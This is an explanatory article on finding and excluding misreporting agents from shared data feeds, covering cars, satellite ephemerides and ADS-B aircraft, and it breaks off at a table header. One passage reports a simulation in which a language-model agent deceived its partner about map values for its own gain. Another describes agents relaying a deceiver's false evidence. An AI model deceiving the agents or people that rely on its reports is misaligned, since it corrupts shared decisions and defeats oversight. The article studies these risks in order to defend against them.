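# Excluding unreliable or misreporting AI agents from shared data feeds

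## What a shared feed is and when a report misleads

A shared feed is a common stream or store of reports that several agents write to and act on. The agents may be satellites, aircraft, cars, robots or programs built on language models. A report is one agent's statement of its own state, of a quantity in the world, or of a result. A shared feed lets an agent use what it cannot observe itself, but also spreads one agent's error to all the others. A network that depends on a feed therefore needs a way to find a misreporting agent, meaning one whose reports repeatedly mislead the rest. It also needs a way to stop those reports from influencing the others (exclusion), and usually a way to let the agent return (readmission).

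Müller, Meuser and colleagues (2019), in *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems*, give a simple case. A car is trying to merge at an intersection where it cannot see the oncoming traffic. A roadside unit, a fixed station with sensors and a radio, reports a gap between two vehicles, and the car pulls out to enter it. If the unit's sensor has missed a third vehicle inside the gap, the car must brake hard or crash. The report may have given the gap's position to within centimetres, but that precision does not help because it does not cover whether the gap is empty.

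### The report and its errors

Suppose agent *i* reports on a quantity whose true value is *x*. What it sends is

z_i = x + b_i + e_i

where e_i is random noise that averages out to zero and b_i is a bias, an error that keeps the same direction from report to report. Some agents also send a declared error, their own statement of how far the report may be from the truth, usually as a standard deviation. An error is undisclosed when the sender does not state its likely size or direction.

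Averaging many reports reduces noise but not bias. In a simulation by Müller and colleagues, each agent's measurements of a car's position had a bias of 0.25 m and noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 m. Averaging fifty measurements, about five seconds' worth, reduces the noise to roughly 0.11 m but leaves the bias at 0.25 m. Sound agents in the simulation know both figures and correct for them before they publish, so the bias is harmful only when the sender has the wrong figure for it, as the roadside unit did in one scenario. That unit re-estimated its own error by comparing its reports with those of the other agents. Over 1,000 runs, its estimates averaged 0.250 m for the bias and 0.765 m for the standard deviation, close to the true values.

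A declared error also gives the receiver a scale for judging the residual, which is the difference between a report and an independent measurement or prediction of the same thing. A residual of 3 m is strong evidence that something is wrong if the declared error is 0.5 m, but unremarkable if it is 5 m. Without a declared error, the receiver has to find the scale elsewhere, which is the main difficulty in the satellite case. A declared error can also be false. Overstating it makes an agent harder to catch but reduces its influence wherever receivers give precise reports more weight. Understating it has the opposite effects.

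This equation does not distinguish between several ways a report can go wrong. Stale data were once correct, but a car moving at 20 m/s is 10 m from where a half-second-old message puts it. A fault is a problem in the sender's own equipment. A corrupted input reaches a sender that is working properly, as when a language-model agent reads a false document and passes on what it says. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave three language models misleading passages and found that one relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 0.12 to 0.43, though no agent was told to deceive.

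An agent may also lie by sending a false report that serves its own interests. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulation with two language-model agents. One knew the true values of the cells on a map, and the other chose cells using only what the first one reported. The informed agent inflated the values of poor cells, so its partner chose those and left the good cells for the informed agent. This is perhaps not very surprising, because the informed agent's instructions rewarded individual advantage as well as joint performance.

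Protecting a feed doesn't require proving that an agent intended to mislead. A receiver usually sees only the effect of a fault or an attack, and a position that is 40 m off looks the same whether the cause is a loose antenna or a forged message. Müller and colleagues therefore put faulty and malicious agents into a single attacker model. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) likewise defines the detection task as sorting messages into correct and incorrect ones, where a correct message reflects the real world.

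Intent still affects how far to trust a detector, because an attacker who knows the test can adapt to it, while a broken sensor does not. A detection rate measured on faults is therefore a poor guide to how well the detector catches deliberate deception. Designers who want a guarantee against both assume the worst case, a Byzantine agent, which may behave in any way, including sending different false reports to different receivers. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals besieging a city try to agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them send conflicting messages. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reserves "malicious" for a weaker opponent, which breaks the rules for updating its state but sends the same value to all its neighbours.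 The survey describes this weaker model as generally suitable for broadcast networks and the Byzantine model as more common where agents send messages to each other separately.

### What a receiver can check

How a receiver can check a report depends on what the report describes. If it describes the sender's own state, such as a car's speed, the sender is best placed to know it, and others can test it only against physical limits or, if they are close enough, with their own sensors. If several agents can observe the same quantity, a receiver can compare their reports directly. If the report makes a claim that anyone can verify with some effort, a single receiver willing to make that effort can settle it without asking the others.

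Verifying a claim may take far less work than producing it. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur uses a puzzle in which a computer must find a string whose hash (a short digest that is practically impossible to work backwards from) ends in *n* zero bits. The time to find one grows in proportion to 2^(n−1), while checking the answer takes the same short time whatever *n* is. Many claims are much harder to check. For example, a receiver can check a report of a traffic jam by driving there, but will get stuck in the jam if the report is true.

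There are four tests for misleading reports, and each relies on an assumption that can fail. Checking for a valid digital signature is not one of them, because a signature only ties a message to a credential. An insider who holds valid keys can still send false data, which is the problem van der Heijden and colleagues study.

A plausibility check tests whether a report is physically or logically possible, given earlier reports and known limits. For example, a receiver can work out the distance travelled from two successive position messages and compare it with the stated speed. The check needs reports from only one sender and works even when most agents nearby are misreporting. But it needs an accurate model of what is possible, and the limits have to be loose enough to admit real outliers such as speeding drivers. Van der Heijden and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose false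 values just inside those limits.

**Independent measurement.** The receiver compares the report with its own sensor data. This assumes that its sensor works properly and has a view of the reported object, but the view is often poor. In the intersection simulation, the merging car gets 10 measurements of the approaching vehicle because its view is blocked, while the other agents get 50. The blocked view makes the car need the report and also limits how well the car can check it.

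A receiver using **peer agreement** judges a report by comparing it with other agents' reports. This requires little knowledge of the subject, but it generally works only if most of the agents within range are sound. If several colluding agents surround a receiver, the sound reports are the ones that deviate.

**Later outcome.** The receiver waits to see whether the report came true and keeps a record of each sender's accuracy. This assumes that the truth eventually comes out and that past accuracy predicts whether the next report will be true. A sensor that broke a minute ago can still have an excellent record. Acting on a report can also change the outcome. Van der Heijden and colleagues note that a false warning of a traffic jam may make drivers slow down near the spot and cause a real one. The record would then credit the sender with a correct report.

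### Why two reports cannot settle a dispute

Take two agents that report the same quantity and disagree. Subtracting one report from the other gives

z_1 − z_2 = (b_1 − b_2) + (e_1 − e_2)

and the true value has dropped out. If the difference is 5 m and the noise is small, the first agent may be 5 m too high, or the second 5 m too low, or each may be wrong by half as much. More reports from the same two agents will measure the disagreement more exactly without showing whose it is. Reilly, Stenn and Sibold (2019), in *Network Time Protocol Best Current Practices*, a guide for people who run the servers that keep computer clocks in step, reach the same conclusion about clocks: when two time sources disagree, it is difficult to know which is correct without information from outside the protocol.

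Lamport and colleagues show that the problem survives even when the receiver can ask about what others heard. A lieutenant receives the order "attack" from his commander, and a second lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". Perhaps the second lieutenant is lying about a loyal commander. Perhaps the commander gave two different orders. The messages that reach the first lieutenant are identical in both cases, so no rule for reading them can separate the two. (How many Byzantine agents a larger network can bear is a matter for the section on networked controllers.)

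A third report helps if its errors are independent of the others. Suppose each of three agents is wrong one time in a hundred, independently, and agents 1 and 2 agree against agent 3. The chance that only agent 3 is wrong is about 0.0098. The chance that agents 1 and 2 are both wrong while agent 3 is right is about 0.0001, and requiring them to give the same wrong value can only lower it. The odds against agent 3 are about 99 to 1. If agents 1 and 2 instead take their data from one sensor that fails one time in a hundred, both explanations have a probability of 0.0099. The odds are then even, so the majority doesn't help the receiver tell which report is wrong.

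Shared causes of error are easy to miss. Reilly and colleagues recommend at least four independent, diverse time sources, and warn that clocks from different vendors may still share a chipset or firmware version. Even four sources were not enough for many computers around the leap second of June 2015, because some operators had configured their servers to spread the extra second over several hours and others had not. These computers found two of their sources agreeing on one time and two on another, though all of the servers may have been working properly.

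Language-model agents' reports can become dependent on one another through the exchange itself. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports that honest agents may keep relaying a deceiver's false evidence after the deceiver has left the group. A receiver that treats those relays as separate witnesses counts one source several times, so the paper recommends that systems keep first-hand evidence apart from repetition. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which agents treat their own agreement as evidence that they are correct. Discussion may not fix this. Becker and colleagues found that when one agent in three had read a false passage, debate did no better than a majority vote over independent answers from a group with the same exposure.

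Müller and colleagues propose another remedy, hidden observers. These are trusted agents, unknown to the agents in dispute, that measure and listen but send nothing until they detect a conflict. They also simulated two cars that colluded to discredit a reliable roadside unit, unaware that the merging car could see them too. With suitable thresholds, the mechanism detected the joint attack about 70% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 5.7% to 11.7% of cases. That is respectable against two attackers among four agents, but the success rate would be a concern in a network that faced such attacks daily.

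### What the network can do about it

The mildest response is to discard one message and leave the sender alone, which suits an impossible value that may never recur. Down-weighting gives all of an agent's reports less influence without removing it. In the scheme of Müller and colleagues a broker, the central service that routes reports between agents, does this in proportion to the conflict. It works out how far each agent's report lies from the view of the largest agreeing group, and an agent that it classes as misbehaving loses a share of its trust equal to

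M × (D − A) / (M − A)

where D is that agent's conflict with the group, A the average conflict over all agents and M the largest. If A is 0.2 and M is 0.6, the worst agent loses 60% of its trust and an agent with a conflict of 0.4 loses 30%. Müller and colleagues prefer this to an outright ban because a ban would be too harsh where misbehaviour happens only occasionally.

Suspension removes an agent while someone investigates. When a user reports a conflict, the same broker temporarily withdraws the certificates of every agent involved and then runs the detection procedure itself. The feed loses some sound reports in the meantime. Revocation, which the scheme reserves for severe cases, cancels the credential an agent needs for its messages to be accepted. Readmission may follow repair, proof of soundness or the passage of time. It matters because detectors sometimes remove agents whose reports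 were sound. Such a false exclusion deprives the feed of good data and removes a sound vote from every later test by peer agreement.

All of this acts on identities, and an identity is only a name or a key. If a new one is easy to create, a revoked agent can return a moment later with a clean record. It can also run many identities at once and outvote its neighbours. Douceur named this the Sybil attack, and such identities are called Sybil identities. He asked whether a network without a central authority could prevent it by making each identity prove that it has its own resources, such as computing power or storage. An attacker with fifty times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can still pass as fifty members. Unless the network tests all identities at the same time, the attacker can use the same machine to pass the tests one after another and collect an unlimited number of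 identities. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers does not help once the attacker controls enough accepted identities to supply the vouchers. Douceur concluded that large systems need some authority, explicit or implicit, that ties identities to distinct entities.

Such an authority reduces privacy. Cars in these networks change pseudonyms so that others cannot track them, but a car with several valid pseudonyms can pose as several cars. Müller and colleagues let only the broker hold the list that links pseudonyms to long-term identities. The broker can then recognize such a car without revealing its identity to others, as long as the broker is honest, which their scheme assumes.

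### Why most flagged agents may be sound

Suppose that 10 agents in a network of 10,000 misreport, and that a test flags 99% of misreporting agents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags about 10 misreporting agents and about 100 of the other 9,990. Even with a test this accurate, only about 9% of the flagged agents misreport, because misreporting agents are rare.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that watches computers for break-ins. In his example, 20 of a million daily log records come from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are correct. Cutting its detection rate to 70% lowers that share only to 58%. The false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate, and the same is true for the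 10,000 agents. Catching all ten misreporting agents raises the share of correct flags from 9% by only about a tenth of a percentage point, while halving the rate of false flags raises it to about 17%.

A 9% yield is quite good if the response is a quick second look, but terrible if it is permanent revocation. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies instead.

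A natural way to wait is to require repeated flags. The table applies the same test up to three times to the 10,000 agents. The last column assumes that one sound agent in 1,000 is falsely flagged every time for a lasting reason, such as a badly surveyed reference point on its route, and that the other false flags remain independent.

| Flags required | Misreporting agents caught | Sound agents caught, if flags are independent | Share of caught agents that misreport | The same share with a lasting cause |
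|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 91% | 48% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 0.01 | 99.9% | 49% |

Repeated flags work very well when they are independent. With the lasting cause, the share stays at about half no matter how many flags the rule requires, because ten sound agents fail every time. If all the false flags had lasting causes, it would stay at about 9%. Requiring more flags helps only if they come from different observers, instruments or places, so that one bad reference cannot produce them all.

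Müller and colleagues give a rough calculation of this kind for a simulation of traffic in Cologne, where a single test caught 45% of false reports and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones. If the feed removes an agent when the test flags all three reports in a batch, and counts each batch separately, then 45 reports are enough to remove 76.1% of misreporting agents and 1.49% of sound ones. The calculation treats the flags as independent. One agent in ten misreports in the simulation, so about 85% of the removed agents are misreporting. With 10 misreporting agents in 10,000, the same rule would remove about 8 of them and 149 sound agents.

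The rule also removes more sound agents the longer it runs, because every batch gives each one another small chance of three false flags. By the same formula, it removes about 14% of sound agents by 450 reports, long after it has removed nearly every misreporting agent. A rule like this therefore needs some form of readmission if it is to run indefinitely.

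## Satellites: judging orbit reports that come without error estimates

Satellite operators publish predictions of where their spacecraft will be over the coming days, so that others can see a possible collision in time to move. Each prediction is a report, and the shared feed is a screening service that collects and compares them. An operator can state how large its error may be, but it often doesn't have to. If a prediction without an error estimate later turns out to be 600 m wrong, the receiver cannot tell whether the operator has begun to misreport or its predictions were never more accurate.

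### How operators share predicted orbits

A predicted orbit, which operators call an ephemeris, is a table of positions and velocities at closely spaced times. NASA's handbook on collision avoidance (2026) recommends about 100 points per orbit and a span of seven days for satellites in low Earth orbit. For a satellite that circles the Earth every 90 minutes, that is about 11,200 rows. NASA also recommends a new ephemeris every day, or three times a day for satellites that come below 500 km, where air drag is stronger.

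The operator's ephemeris, its prediction of the satellite's path, should include planned manoeuvres, which only the operator knows. Two US Space Force squadrons maintain a catalogue of objects in orbit from radar and telescope observations, but a prediction from the catalogue assumes the satellite will keep coasting. The Space Force therefore screens both its own prediction and the operator's. Its software moves an imaginary volume along the satellite's predicted path and sends the operator a message if another object enters it.

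The Office of Space Commerce, part of the US Department of Commerce, is taking over this work for civil and commercial operators with its Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS). The office's *TraCSS User Handbook* (2026) describes two daily screenings of every catalogued object against every other, and four more of selected satellites against everything. For operators' ephemerides for satellites near the Earth, it gives a screening box of 2 km vertically and 25 km in the other two directions.

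Most objects that enter a box this large pass at a harmless distance, so operators rank the encounters by probability of collision. This depends on the predicted miss distance, the sizes of the two objects and the uncertainty in both positions. NASA recommends a manoeuvre when the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000.

### What a covariance adds

The expected error in an orbit is usually reported as a covariance, a matrix that gives the error's size and shape. For position alone, it contains three variances, one for each direction, and three numbers that describe how errors in different directions are correlated. It can be pictured as an ellipsoid around the predicted position, often long and thin along the direction of travel because, when the drag estimate is wrong, the satellite arrives earlier or later than predicted but stays close to its predicted path. A covariance serves the same purpose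 as the quality codes that aircraft broadcast with their positions, or a language model's stated confidence in an answer.

Whether an operator must supply an error estimate, or covariance, depends on the service. The Office of Space Commerce's *Orbit Comprehensive Message (OCM) Specification for Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS)* (2025) makes the covariance optional. It recommends including one because without it TraCSS cannot provide a probability of collision and nobody can adequately assess the quality of the ephemeris. The TraCSS data policy lists "ephemerides with covariance" among the data the office shares (Office of Space Commerce, 2025), so a reader could easily expect every ephemeris to include one.

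SpaceX's Starlink satellite network runs its own screening service, which also recommends a covariance but does not require one. NASA asks for a realistic covariance at every point of the ephemeris. Its handbook explains rules that bind NASA's own missions but is only advice for other operators. AIAA's *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* (2026), whose signatories include Amazon Leo, Eutelsat and Iridium, is likewise a reference on good practice.

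### The residual test

Suppose an operator predicts a position and a tracker later measures where the satellite really was. The residual *r*, the predicted position minus the measured one, equals the operator's error minus the tracker's. If the two errors are independent and neither has a bias, their covariances add:

S = P + R

where P is the operator's declared covariance and R the tracker's. The test then computes

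d² = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

which is easiest to read when errors in the three directions are unrelated. S then contains only three variances, and the formula becomes

d² = r₁²/S₁ + r₂²/S₂ + r₃²/S₃

Each term is the residual in one direction, measured in standard deviations and squared. If the declared covariance is right and the errors are normally distributed, d² follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, so it averages 3 and exceeds 7.81 only 5% of the time. When errors in different directions are correlated, the inverse covariance matrix in effect rotates the axes so that the errors along them are uncorrelated, and the same limit applies. In the previous edition of the handbook, NASA (2023) uses this formula and calls d² the squared Mahalanobis distance.

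The shape of the ellipsoid can matter more than the length of the residual. Suppose the combined standard deviations are 500 m along the track and 50 m in each of the other directions. A 600 m residual along the track gives a d² of 1.4, which is unremarkable, but a 200 m vertical residual gives 16, far over the limit.

A one-dimensional example shows how the declared error affects the way a residual is judged. Suppose the residual is 600 m and the tracker is accurate to 100 m. If the operator declares an error of 500 m, the combined standard deviation is √(500² + 100²), or 510 m, and the residual is 1.2 standard deviations. If the operator declares 50 m, the combined standard deviation is 112 m and the same residual is 5.4 standard deviations, which an honest operator would almost never produce.

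The calculation can't be done without P. The residual still shows that the prediction missed by roughly 600 m, but it doesn't establish whether the sender is reliable, because any sender with a true error of about 290 m or more would pass at the 95% level.

Even with P, one failed check proves little about an operator. If a tracker checks three ephemerides a day and the results are independent, an honest operator's ephemerides will exceed the 95% limit about once a week.

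### Are the declared errors realistic?

A declared covariance describes a distribution of errors, but each prediction yields only one error to compare with it. NASA (2023) therefore pools d² values from many predictions and tests whether they follow a chi-square distribution. The quickest check is the average. If it is 12 instead of the expected 3, the true errors are about twice as large as the declared ones, since d² grows with the square of the error.

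The average can be badly misleading, though. An operator with nine values of 1/3 and one of 27 has an average of 3, even though it overstated its error nine times and made one enormous miss. NASA prefers to compare the whole distribution with the expected one, using the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which adds up the squared gaps between the two curves. It advises against a rival statistic that gives more weight to extreme values, because stray outliers often get into the data. That advice is sensible for an operator tuning its own error model, but someone looking for a misreporting operator would want to keep the outliers, because they may be evidence of misreporting.

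The comparison also needs good reference data, ideally about ten times as accurate as the prediction in each direction. The samples must be close to independent. An ephemeris with a point every minute offers 120 comparisons within two hours, but these are so strongly related that they add little to a single one. NASA advises taking one comparison from each ephemeris for a given look-ahead time, and choosing ephemerides that share less than half of their tracking data. (In August 2026 NASA moved the technical appendices into a separate book, Krage (2026), in *NASA Spacecraft Conjunction Assessment and Collision Avoidance Best Practices Handbook, Volume 2*, so details of the procedure may since have changed.)

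Honest operators can badly misjudge their own errors. *Realistic Covariance Generation for the GPM Spacecraft* (Hesar, Duncan and Pawloski, 2018) studied a satellite that measures rain and snow from about 400 km up. The flight team's stated uncertainty was much smaller than the errors in its predictions. The remedy was to add noise to the error model until the stated and observed errors matched. A screening service that applied the residual test to the original figures would have repeatedly flagged a well-run NASA mission.

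Sources disagree about how common the problem is. According to NASA (2023), operators' covariances vary much more in quality than those in the Space Force catalogue, which the Space Force has spent about twenty years improving. The Space Data Association's *How the Space Safety Portal's use of synthetic covariance drives accuracy* (2026) argues that neither the catalogue nor most operators' ephemerides come with a realistic covariance. The association, through which operators pool their data, is promoting a service that fills this gap, and NASA is a close partner of the Space Force, so neither is a neutral judge of the catalogue. Both agree, however, that operators' own error estimates are often poor.

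This does not spoil every calculation, because in most encounters the other object's uncertainty is larger. NASA estimates that the operator's own covariance plays a substantial part in somewhat over 10% of encounters.

### What services do with a poor or missing covariance

The screening still works without a covariance, because the software only needs positions to check whether an object enters the box. But operators cannot calculate a probability of collision without one, so they have to use the miss distance or another measure of risk.

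A service can also supply a standard error estimate of its own. When an operator sends no covariance for a spacecraft around the Moon or Mars, where no independent catalogue exists, NASA's screening team uses typical uncertainties from the mission's navigators. This is reasonable for a handful of well-tracked missions, but a service cannot tell from a typical figure that one sender has become much worse than usual.

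The Space Data Association builds a "synthetic covariance" by comparing an operator's successive ephemerides. Suppose Monday's and Tuesday's predictions for Friday noon differ by 300 m. At least one must be wrong by 150 m or more, so the difference gives some indication of the error even if the operator provides no estimate. But this comparison doesn't reveal a steady bias. If an antenna has a constant measurement error, every prediction may land within 30 m of the last and 400 m from the truth. So the association also checks ephemerides against independent data and tells members about the biases it finds. It notes that most operators lack a large enough antenna network to find such biases themselves.

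Sometimes it is best not to act on the data. NASA usually treats a prediction as unfit for deciding on a manoeuvre if it covers a longer period than the tracking data it is based on. A manoeuvre based on such a prediction could make a collision more likely.

TraCSS also planned to improve the data going into the feed. In a June 2024 presentation, the Office of Space Commerce (2024) listed better operator ephemerides as an area of investment and showed quality assurance as a step in the data flow.

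All of these remedies correct or set aside the prediction but keep the operator in the feed. This makes sense because an excluded operator's satellite would still be in orbit, and other operators would lose the only source of its manoeuvre plans. They could fall back on the catalogue, but if the satellite manoeuvres often, its operator's somewhat inaccurate ephemeris may be much better than an accurate forecast of a path the satellite is about to leave.

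### Estimating an undisclosed error from history

When an orbit report includes no error estimate, the receiver can try to work one out from past residuals. If ten independent along-track residuals have a standard deviation of 510 m, and the tracker is known to be accurate to 100 m, then the operator's own error is √(510² − 100²), or about 500 m.

Ten residuals give only a rough answer, however. If the errors are normal, the 95% range for the true standard deviation runs from

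s × √(9/19.02) to s × √(9/2.70)

where s is the estimate. The two divisors are chi-square values for nine degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of residuals because the data must also supply the mean. The true value therefore lies between about 0.69 and 1.83 times the estimate. After subtracting the tracker's share, the operator's error could be anything from about 340 m to 930 m.

A test based on this estimate needs a looser limit because the estimate is uncertain. If the standard deviation were known to be 510 m, the 95% limit for a new residual would be 1,000 m. When it is estimated from ten residuals, the limit rises to about 1,210 m. A hundred independent residuals would narrow the range for the true standard deviation to between 0.88 and 1.16 times the estimate. But if each ephemeris uses four days of tracking data and successive samples may share at most half of it, collecting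 a hundred samples takes more than six months, compared with at least 18 days for ten.

The mean of the residuals can reveal a bias, provided the reference has none. With so few data, the mean is also imprecise. In this example, a bias of less than about 365 m would not stand out from the noise.

### When a good record misleads

Past residuals predict future errors only if conditions stay the same, and a manoeuvre changes them. A burn that alters a satellite's speed by 1 cm/s along its path shifts its position by about 2.6 km after a day. If the operator does not report the burn, its record of 50 m accuracy is no guide to the next prediction. If the operator reports the burn but a receiver compares its ephemeris with a catalogue prediction that omits the burn, the honest operator will seem to be wrong. A fair comparison uses tracking data from after the burn.

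Errors also change without any action by the operator. In its *Space Safety Best Practices*, Starlink names drag as the main external source of uncertainty in low orbit and says its fluctuations are hard to predict. An error record from a calm month will make predictions in a disturbed month look more accurate than they are. Pooling residuals from both months would produce a test that is too strict on disturbed days and too lenient on calm ones.

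A bias that the operator shares with the reference is harder to deal with because it cancels out of the residual. If both place the satellite 400 m too far forward, the subtraction gives zero. Related errors also make S = P + R too large. Suppose the operator and reference use the same drag forecast, which adds a shared error with a standard deviation of 400 m, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 100 m. Both correctly report a total of 412 m. Adding the covariances gives a combined standard deviation of 583 m, but the residual's standard deviation is only 141 m because the shared error cancels. An additional false shift of 600 m then looks like 1.0 standard deviations when it is really 4.2. NASA recommends considering the removal of such shared error when computing the probability of collision, but this requires knowing how large the shared error is.

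An operator could also publish accurate ephemerides for a year, then leave out one burn when it matters. Once a tracker measured the new path, the long accurate record would make the false prediction easy to recognize, but the other operator has to decide before the encounter. NASA warns that a new trajectory may wait up to 16 hours for a result, because the Space Force screens once every eight hours. In that time, the 1 cm/s burn shifts the satellite 1.7 km from its predicted position.

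### Combining reports whose errors may be related

If two sources report the same position, a receiver may want to merge the reports. The standard method weights each report by the inverse of its covariance and assumes that the errors are independent, so it treats a copy of a report as new evidence. If a report is accurate to 100 m, merging two copies of it gives an estimate that appears accurate to 71 m, and merging a hundred copies gives one that appears accurate to 10 m.

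Julier and Uhlmann (1997), in *A Non-Divergent Estimation Algorithm in the Presence of Unknown Correlations*, proposed a method called covariance intersection that avoids this. For reports a and b with covariances A and B, the merged report c and its covariance C are

C⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

c = C[ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b]

where ω is a number between 0 and 1 that the receiver picks to make C as small as possible. Because the two weights add up to one, a copy adds nothing. A hundred copies of the 100 m report still give 100 m.

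The method gives up some precision for this safety. Suppose one source is accurate to 50 m vertically and 500 m along the track, and another is the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a merged error of 70 m in each direction. If the sources were independent, the standard method would correctly give 50 m.

A calculation in one dimension shows that the merged report's declared variance, C, is never smaller than its true variance, however the two errors are related. Let the true standard deviations be σ_a and σ_b. The merged report's standard deviation is largest when the two errors always move together, and it is then C × [ω/σ_a + (1 − ω)/σ_b]. The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, so the variance is at most C² × [ω/σ_a² + (1 − ω)/σ_b²]. The last bracket is 1/C by definition, so the variance is at most C.

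This proof assumes that A and B are at least as large as the true error covariances. Covariance intersection works even when the relation between two errors is unknown, but it requires the size of each. If a sender declares no error, the formula has no A. If a sender understates its error, the method gives its report too much weight. In one dimension, the smallest C always comes from putting all the weight on the report with the smaller declared error, so a sender that is accurate to 500 m but claims 50 m would completely displace an honest source that is accurate to 100 m.

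### What a false declaration can gain

A source can also easily distort the standard method's result by understating its error, though less completely. If two sources honestly declare errors of 500 m and 100 m, the worse one gets 4% of the weight and the merged position is accurate to 98 m. If the worse source instead claims 50 m, its weight rises to 80% and the merged position is accurate only to about 400 m, while the merged position's declared error is 45 m. The Space Force reduces its exposure to this by screening the operator's ephemeris and its own prediction separately.

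Understating its error is risky for the sender, because the residual test detects it quickly. With a tracker accurate to 100 m, about two thirds of this sender's predictions would fail the test at the 95% level.

An operator that overstates its error, declaring 500 m when it is good to 50 m, will hardly ever fail a test that flags only large values of d², and it can hide a false shift of several hundred metres inside the margin. A pool of past values can still expose the overstatement. In one dimension d² should average 1, but this operator's would average 0.05. If the declared errors were accurate, ten values would add up to less than 3.2 only 2.5% of the time, while this operator's would typically add up to about 0.5. The service therefore also has to treat unusually low values as a warning, as NASA's comparison of whole distributions does.

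A service could discourage both kinds of false declaration by scoring each report with

ln S + r²/S

where a lower score is better. Declaring a large error raises the first term and declaring a small one raises the second. The expected score is lowest when S is the true variance of the residual. With the same tracker, an operator that is good to 50 m would average 10.4 if it were honest and 12.5 if it declared 500 m. But if it claimed 10 m, it would average just under 10.5. A tracker that is only good to 100 m can barely tell a 10 m error from a 50 m one, so there is little to stop operators from making small boasts.

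### Probability dilution

An overstated error can also lower the computed probability of collision. Consider a fast encounter in which the combined uncertainty is the same in both directions across the line of approach. If the error is large compared with the satellites, the probability is approximately

Pc = (a²/2σ²) × exp(−m²/2σ²)

where a is the combined radius of the two objects, m the predicted miss distance and σ the combined standard deviation in each direction. TraCSS assumes a radius of 5 m for a satellite of unknown size, so a is 10 m for two of them.

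If two satellites are predicted to miss each other by 200 m and σ is small, a collision would require an improbably large error. The probability of collision rises with σ until it peaks at about 1 in 1,100 when σ is 141 m, then falls as σ grows further. This decline, called probability dilution, occurs because the same total probability is spread over a larger area and the satellites occupy a smaller share of it.

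| Combined error (σ) | Probability of collision at a predicted miss of 200 m | Largest miss that calls for a manoeuvre at 1 in 10,000 | Largest miss that calls for one under a 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1 in 149,000 | 163 m | 132 m |
| 100 m | 1 in 1,480 | 280 m | 255 m |
| 500 m | 1 in 5,400 | 589 m | 1,234 m |
| 1,000 m | 1 in 20,400 | none | 2,458 m |

When σ exceeds 707 m, the collision probability stays below 1 in 10,000 even if the predicted miss distance is zero. An operator can therefore keep its encounters under the usual threshold by declaring a large enough error. NASA partly guards against this by manoeuvring whenever the predicted miss is smaller than the combined radius, here 10 m. But with an error of 1 km, two satellites on course to collide will have a predicted miss that small only about once in 20,000 times.

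Understating σ can also hide the danger. If the true σ is 141 m and the declared σ is 50 m, the computed collision probability for the 200 m miss is too low by a factor of more than 100.

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argued that dilution is a symptom of a deeper fault. They proved that any method that expresses uncertainty about a fixed fact as a probability distribution will consistently give high probability to some false statements. Here, with poor enough data, the method gives high probability to "these satellites will miss each other" whether or not it is true. They recommended moving a satellite whenever the regions of uncertainty around the two objects overlap. The last column of the table applies this idea to a 95% region for the objects' relative position. If the declared errors are right, the rule catches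 at least 95% of true collision courses, however poor the data.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) agreed in *Confidence in Confidence Distributions!* that the usual calculation has this problem, but disputed how far it extends. They showed that confidence distributions can avoid it. These also spread confidence over possible values, but are built directly for the quantity of interest.

Someone defending the usual calculation could also answer that 1 in 20,400 is correct as a frequency. If all relative positions are equally likely beforehand, about one in 20,400 such encounters ends in a collision. Both sides can be right, because the probability is the share of encounters that end in a collision, while Balch and colleagues want to limit the share of collision courses that an operator ignores. When the data are poor, the first share can be tiny while the second is close to 100%.

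Limiting the second share requires many manoeuvres when errors are large. If passing objects are spread evenly, an operator using the 95% region has to manoeuvre more than 90 times as often with an error of 1 km as with an error of 100 m. NASA lists the method of Balch and colleagues among several that are generally considered more conservative, and encourages operators who want more caution to use such methods. It still recommends using the probability of collision because, it says, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 has balanced safety against disruption to missions. It adds that most encounters drop to a low risk as new tracking data arrive, so waiting often removes the need for a manoeuvre.

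This defence is reasonable when σ is large because data is lacking, since more tracking will shrink it. It is weaker when an operator falsely declares a large σ, because more tracking by others will not change the declaration. Under the overlap rule, such an operator could no longer hide a danger this way, but it would make its neighbours use fuel to avoid encounters that an honest declaration would have shown to be harmless.

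## Aircraft: the FAA's list of transmitters whose positions are filtered out

An aircraft in busy US airspace has to broadcast an error estimate along with its position, whereas a satellite operator can publish a prediction without one. The aircraft uses ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), a radio system in which each aircraft calculates its own position, usually from GPS, and transmits it at least once a second. Controllers use these reports to keep aircraft apart, and pilots with a suitable receiver see them on a cockpit display.

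The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, has required ADS-B transmitters in most busy airspace since January 2020. Some transmitters send wrong data. The FAA can put an aircraft whose transmitter does this on its No Services Aircraft List. FAA computers then discard the aircraft's ADS-B reports before they reach controllers.

### What the quality codes mean

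The table lists the four position-related codes and the limits in force in July 2026, from *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

| Code | What it describes | Limit |
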